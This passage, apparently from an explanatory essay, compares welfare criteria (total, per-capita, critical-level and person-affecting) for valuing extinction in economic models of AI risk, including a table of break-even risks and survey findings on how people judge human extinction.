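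Their most damaging example involves three people. In the first outcome, people with well-being of 21 and 31 are born in period 1, and a person with 11 is born in period 2. The average well-being in each period is 26 and 11, which sum to 37. In the second outcome, everyone's well-being is one unit lower, and the person who had 21 is born in period 2 instead. The averages are now 30 and 15, so the sum rises to 45 although everyone is worse off. This can't happen in Jones's model, where births occur at the same time with and without AI, but it could if AI led people to have children later.

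Tarsney and colleagues add that economists use sums of averages partly out of convenience and tradition. They think convenience is a poor excuse, because over a long future the results can differ greatly from those of any more plausible criterion.

The sum of averages doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion either, because a long enough series of barely good generations can outweigh a shorter series of excellent ones. Grill discusses this objection, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, using a scale on which 1 is almost neutral and 1,000 may be the best possible life. Five million years at 1,000 are worth the same as 5 billion years at 1. Grill accepts this result but suggests that anyone who finds it repugnant could give extra weight to high averages.

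Discounting removes Hurka's problem but gives a long future too little weight. At ρ = 1 percent, an endless future at level 1 is worth only about as much as the next five weeks at level 1,000. Discounting doesn't remove the repugnant conclusion for total welfare, because the enormous population could all live at the same time.

Grill accepts that a succession of single people, each cloning herself on her deathbed, could score as well as a large population. He suggests adding a separate value for having enough people, or for the culture and diversity that a larger population makes possible. He also applies his averages only to future lives with positive well-being, and leaves people now alive and future lives of suffering to some other principle. This restriction makes his theory more plausible, but an economic model of AI risk couldn't use the theory without that other principle, because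 an immediate extinction would kill everyone now alive.

### Partial weights and critical levels

With a population weight ν between 0 and 1, the loss from extinction falls between the losses under the per-capita and total criteria. If ρ is 3 percent, population grows at 1 percent and utility is constant, the loss at ν = ½ is 40 present years, compared with the 33 found earlier for the per-capita criterion and 50 for the total criterion.

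The compromise keeps some of the faults of both. If $N$ people have an average utility of $a$, the year's score is $N^\nu a$. Differentiating this shows that one more person with utility $u$ raises the score only if

$$u > (1 - \nu)\,a.$$

At ν = ½ and an average utility of 6, adding a person improves the world only if that person's utility is above 3. The value of a new life therefore depends on how well everyone else lives, as it does under per-capita welfare. The repugnant conclusion also remains, because enough barely good lives still outweigh a smaller number of much better ones. Under total welfare, just over 6 trillion people with a utility of 0.01 outweigh 10 billion people with a utility of 6. At ν = ½, it takes about 3.6 quadrillion.

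Variable-value views, which Mogensen also discusses, replace $N^\nu$ with a weight that approaches an upper limit as the population grows. No number of barely good lives can then outweigh a large population of excellent ones. But if the weight covers everyone who ever lives, these views behave almost like the timeless average once the population is large, so distant lives become relevant again.

Critical-level views keep the total but subtract a fixed amount $k$ for each person. A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above $k$, whatever anyone else's welfare is. Philosophers usually apply the critical level to a whole life. Jones's model can include a yearly version by replacing utility $u$ with $u - k$, while the years after extinction still score zero. With constant utility, the loss from extinction per person alive today is then

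$$\frac{u - k}{\rho - n}.$$

At a utility of 6, a critical level $k$ of 3 halves the loss from extinction, and a critical level above 6 would make extinction a gain. A planner who loses less from extinction accepts more risk for faster growth. With an effective discount rate of 2 percent, a critical level of 3 raises the total planner's break-even risk from 4.9 to 8.7 percent at γ = 2, and from 36.4 to 50 percent under log utility. In this model, raising $k$ by 1 has the same effect as lowering Jones's value of a year of life from 6 to 5.

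A positive critical level makes some lives count as losses even though they are good for those who live them. Mogensen thinks most animals' lives would count as losses in this way, so the world would be better without nearly all of them. Giving animals a lower critical level avoids this, but if the level for ants is zero, enough barely contented ants can outweigh any human population.

The economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy of copied human minds, where copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen notes that this future might be very good when judged by total welfare. But if a life adds value only when its lifetime welfare exceeds a critical level, this future would be a moral catastrophe, because such short lives could hardly reach that level.

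### If people who never exist lose nothing

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can lead to neutrality about creating happy people. If an outcome can be better or worse only for people who would exist either way, creating a happy person benefits nobody. Extinction then harms the people it kills, but not the people who would have been born later.

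The simplest way to put this into a model is to count only people alive today. Suppose the utility discount rate ρ is 2 percent and the birth and death rates are both 1 percent. People alive today die off at 1 percent a year, so the planner discounts their future utility at 3 percent. If utility per person is constant, the loss from extinction equals 33 years of current utility, compared with 50 years if later generations count.

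Neutrality is harder to state consistently than it seems. Mogensen presents a problem that the philosopher John Broome raised. Suppose Ann has a well-being of 5, and Ben could exist with a well-being of 5 or 6. If adding Ben leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the world must be equally good whether he has 5 or 6, even though 6 is better for Ben and no worse for Ann.

Defenders of neutrality can instead hold that the worlds with and without Ben can't be ranked. Surprisingly, adding Ben can then cancel a gain to Ann. Compare Ann alone at 5 with Ann at 6 and Ben at 1. Ann is better off in the second world, and adding Ben is supposed to be neutral, so the second world seems better. But a world where both have 5 is better than the second, because it is equal and has a higher total. Under neutrality, that world isn't better than Ann alone at 5, so the second world can't be either.

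Some philosophers have argued that if adding happy lives is neutral and adding miserable lives is bad, extinction would be desirable, because some future people are bound to be miserable. Mogensen replies that this argument fails because neutral lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones. But neutral lives can also cancel other reasons to want humanity to continue, which makes it hard to show that survival would be better.

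An economic planner has to rank every pair of options, so the models can't easily include this kind of neutrality. Counting only people alive today gives a complete ranking, but it ignores the happiness and suffering of future people, even those who will certainly be born.

The next table compares these views when human births and deaths are the same with and without AI. It uses γ = 2, ρ = 2 percent, a constant human population and Jones's growth rates. In the last column, AI also creates 10,000 digital minds per human, each with a utility of 0.01.

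| Criterion | Break-even risk with faster growth only | Break-even risk with digital minds as well |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.9% | 93.9% |
| Population weight of ½ | 4.9% | Refuses even a safe AI |
| Per-capita | 4.9% | Refuses even a safe AI |
| Total with a critical level of 3 | 8.7% | Refuses even a safe AI |
| Only people alive today | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The total and per-capita welfare criteria lead to fairly similar recommendations about an AI that only speeds up growth, but completely different ones about an AI that fills the world with barely happy minds.

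### What surveys find

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim that most people underrate what makes extinction uniquely bad. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then chose which difference in badness was larger, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent deaths or the one between 80 percent deaths and extinction. Other groups saw versions about zebras or mass sterilization, a version with a reminder of the long-term consequences, or one in which survivors would have a very long and happy future. The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they chose the second difference.

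| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term consequences pointed out | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The majority's answer to the basic question fits the per-capita criterion badly, because a per-capita planner always finds extinction uniquely bad if the survivors of a smaller disaster live as well as before. It does fit a planner who counts only people alive today, or a total planner who expects no recovery. In the happy-future version, participants learned that the population would recover to its original size, so a total planner would agree with the majority that extinction is uniquely bad.

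Schubert and colleagues warn that the basic answers may not reflect people's considered views, since many participants seem not to have thought about the long term. In the two large samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence for that view, though reflective people can make the same mistake as each other.

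In one of nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how adding one person would change it. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. These answers conflict with the view that adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse. They don't show whether participants cared about total or average welfare, because adding a happy person to this world raises both.

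Other experiments in the series compared totals and averages directly, and participants cared about both. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, as in Parfit's example. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the higher total grew stronger.

People also seem to want more than a slight surplus of happiness over suffering. When happy and unhappy people in an imagined world had equally intense experiences, participants on average required about 62 percent to be happy before they thought the world was better than nothing. The most common answer, however, was 51 percent, so a large group weighed happiness and suffering almost equally.

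David Reinstein, summarizing two expert evaluations of this research for The Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's views on population. Views were mixed in an earlier survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe. Of the participants, 46 percent thought a larger population was better than a smaller one when lives were excellent, and 35 percent thought so when lives were merely good. Some participants were worried about overpopulation, so their answers may partly reflect beliefs about the real world.

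The newest survey evidence is in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad. The main reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress, which none of the welfare functions above includes.

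Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. In one experiment, the typical answer among Americans was 20 percent, but it was 9.5 percent among those who had first considered a risk to a city of a million people. Yet the two groups gave extinction the same priority when they compared it with healthcare, education and other public concerns. People's stated thresholds evidently don't determine their priorities, so a modeler can't treat the thresholds as measured break-even risks.

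Most people in these surveys regard the death of 80 percent of humanity as an enormous loss, which counts against the per-capita criterion if a planner is supposed to act for the public. But the surveys can't supply a value for ν, because a few extra sentences in the question raise the share who find extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 77 percent. They also don't settle how much future lives should count, since only people alive today can answer the questions.
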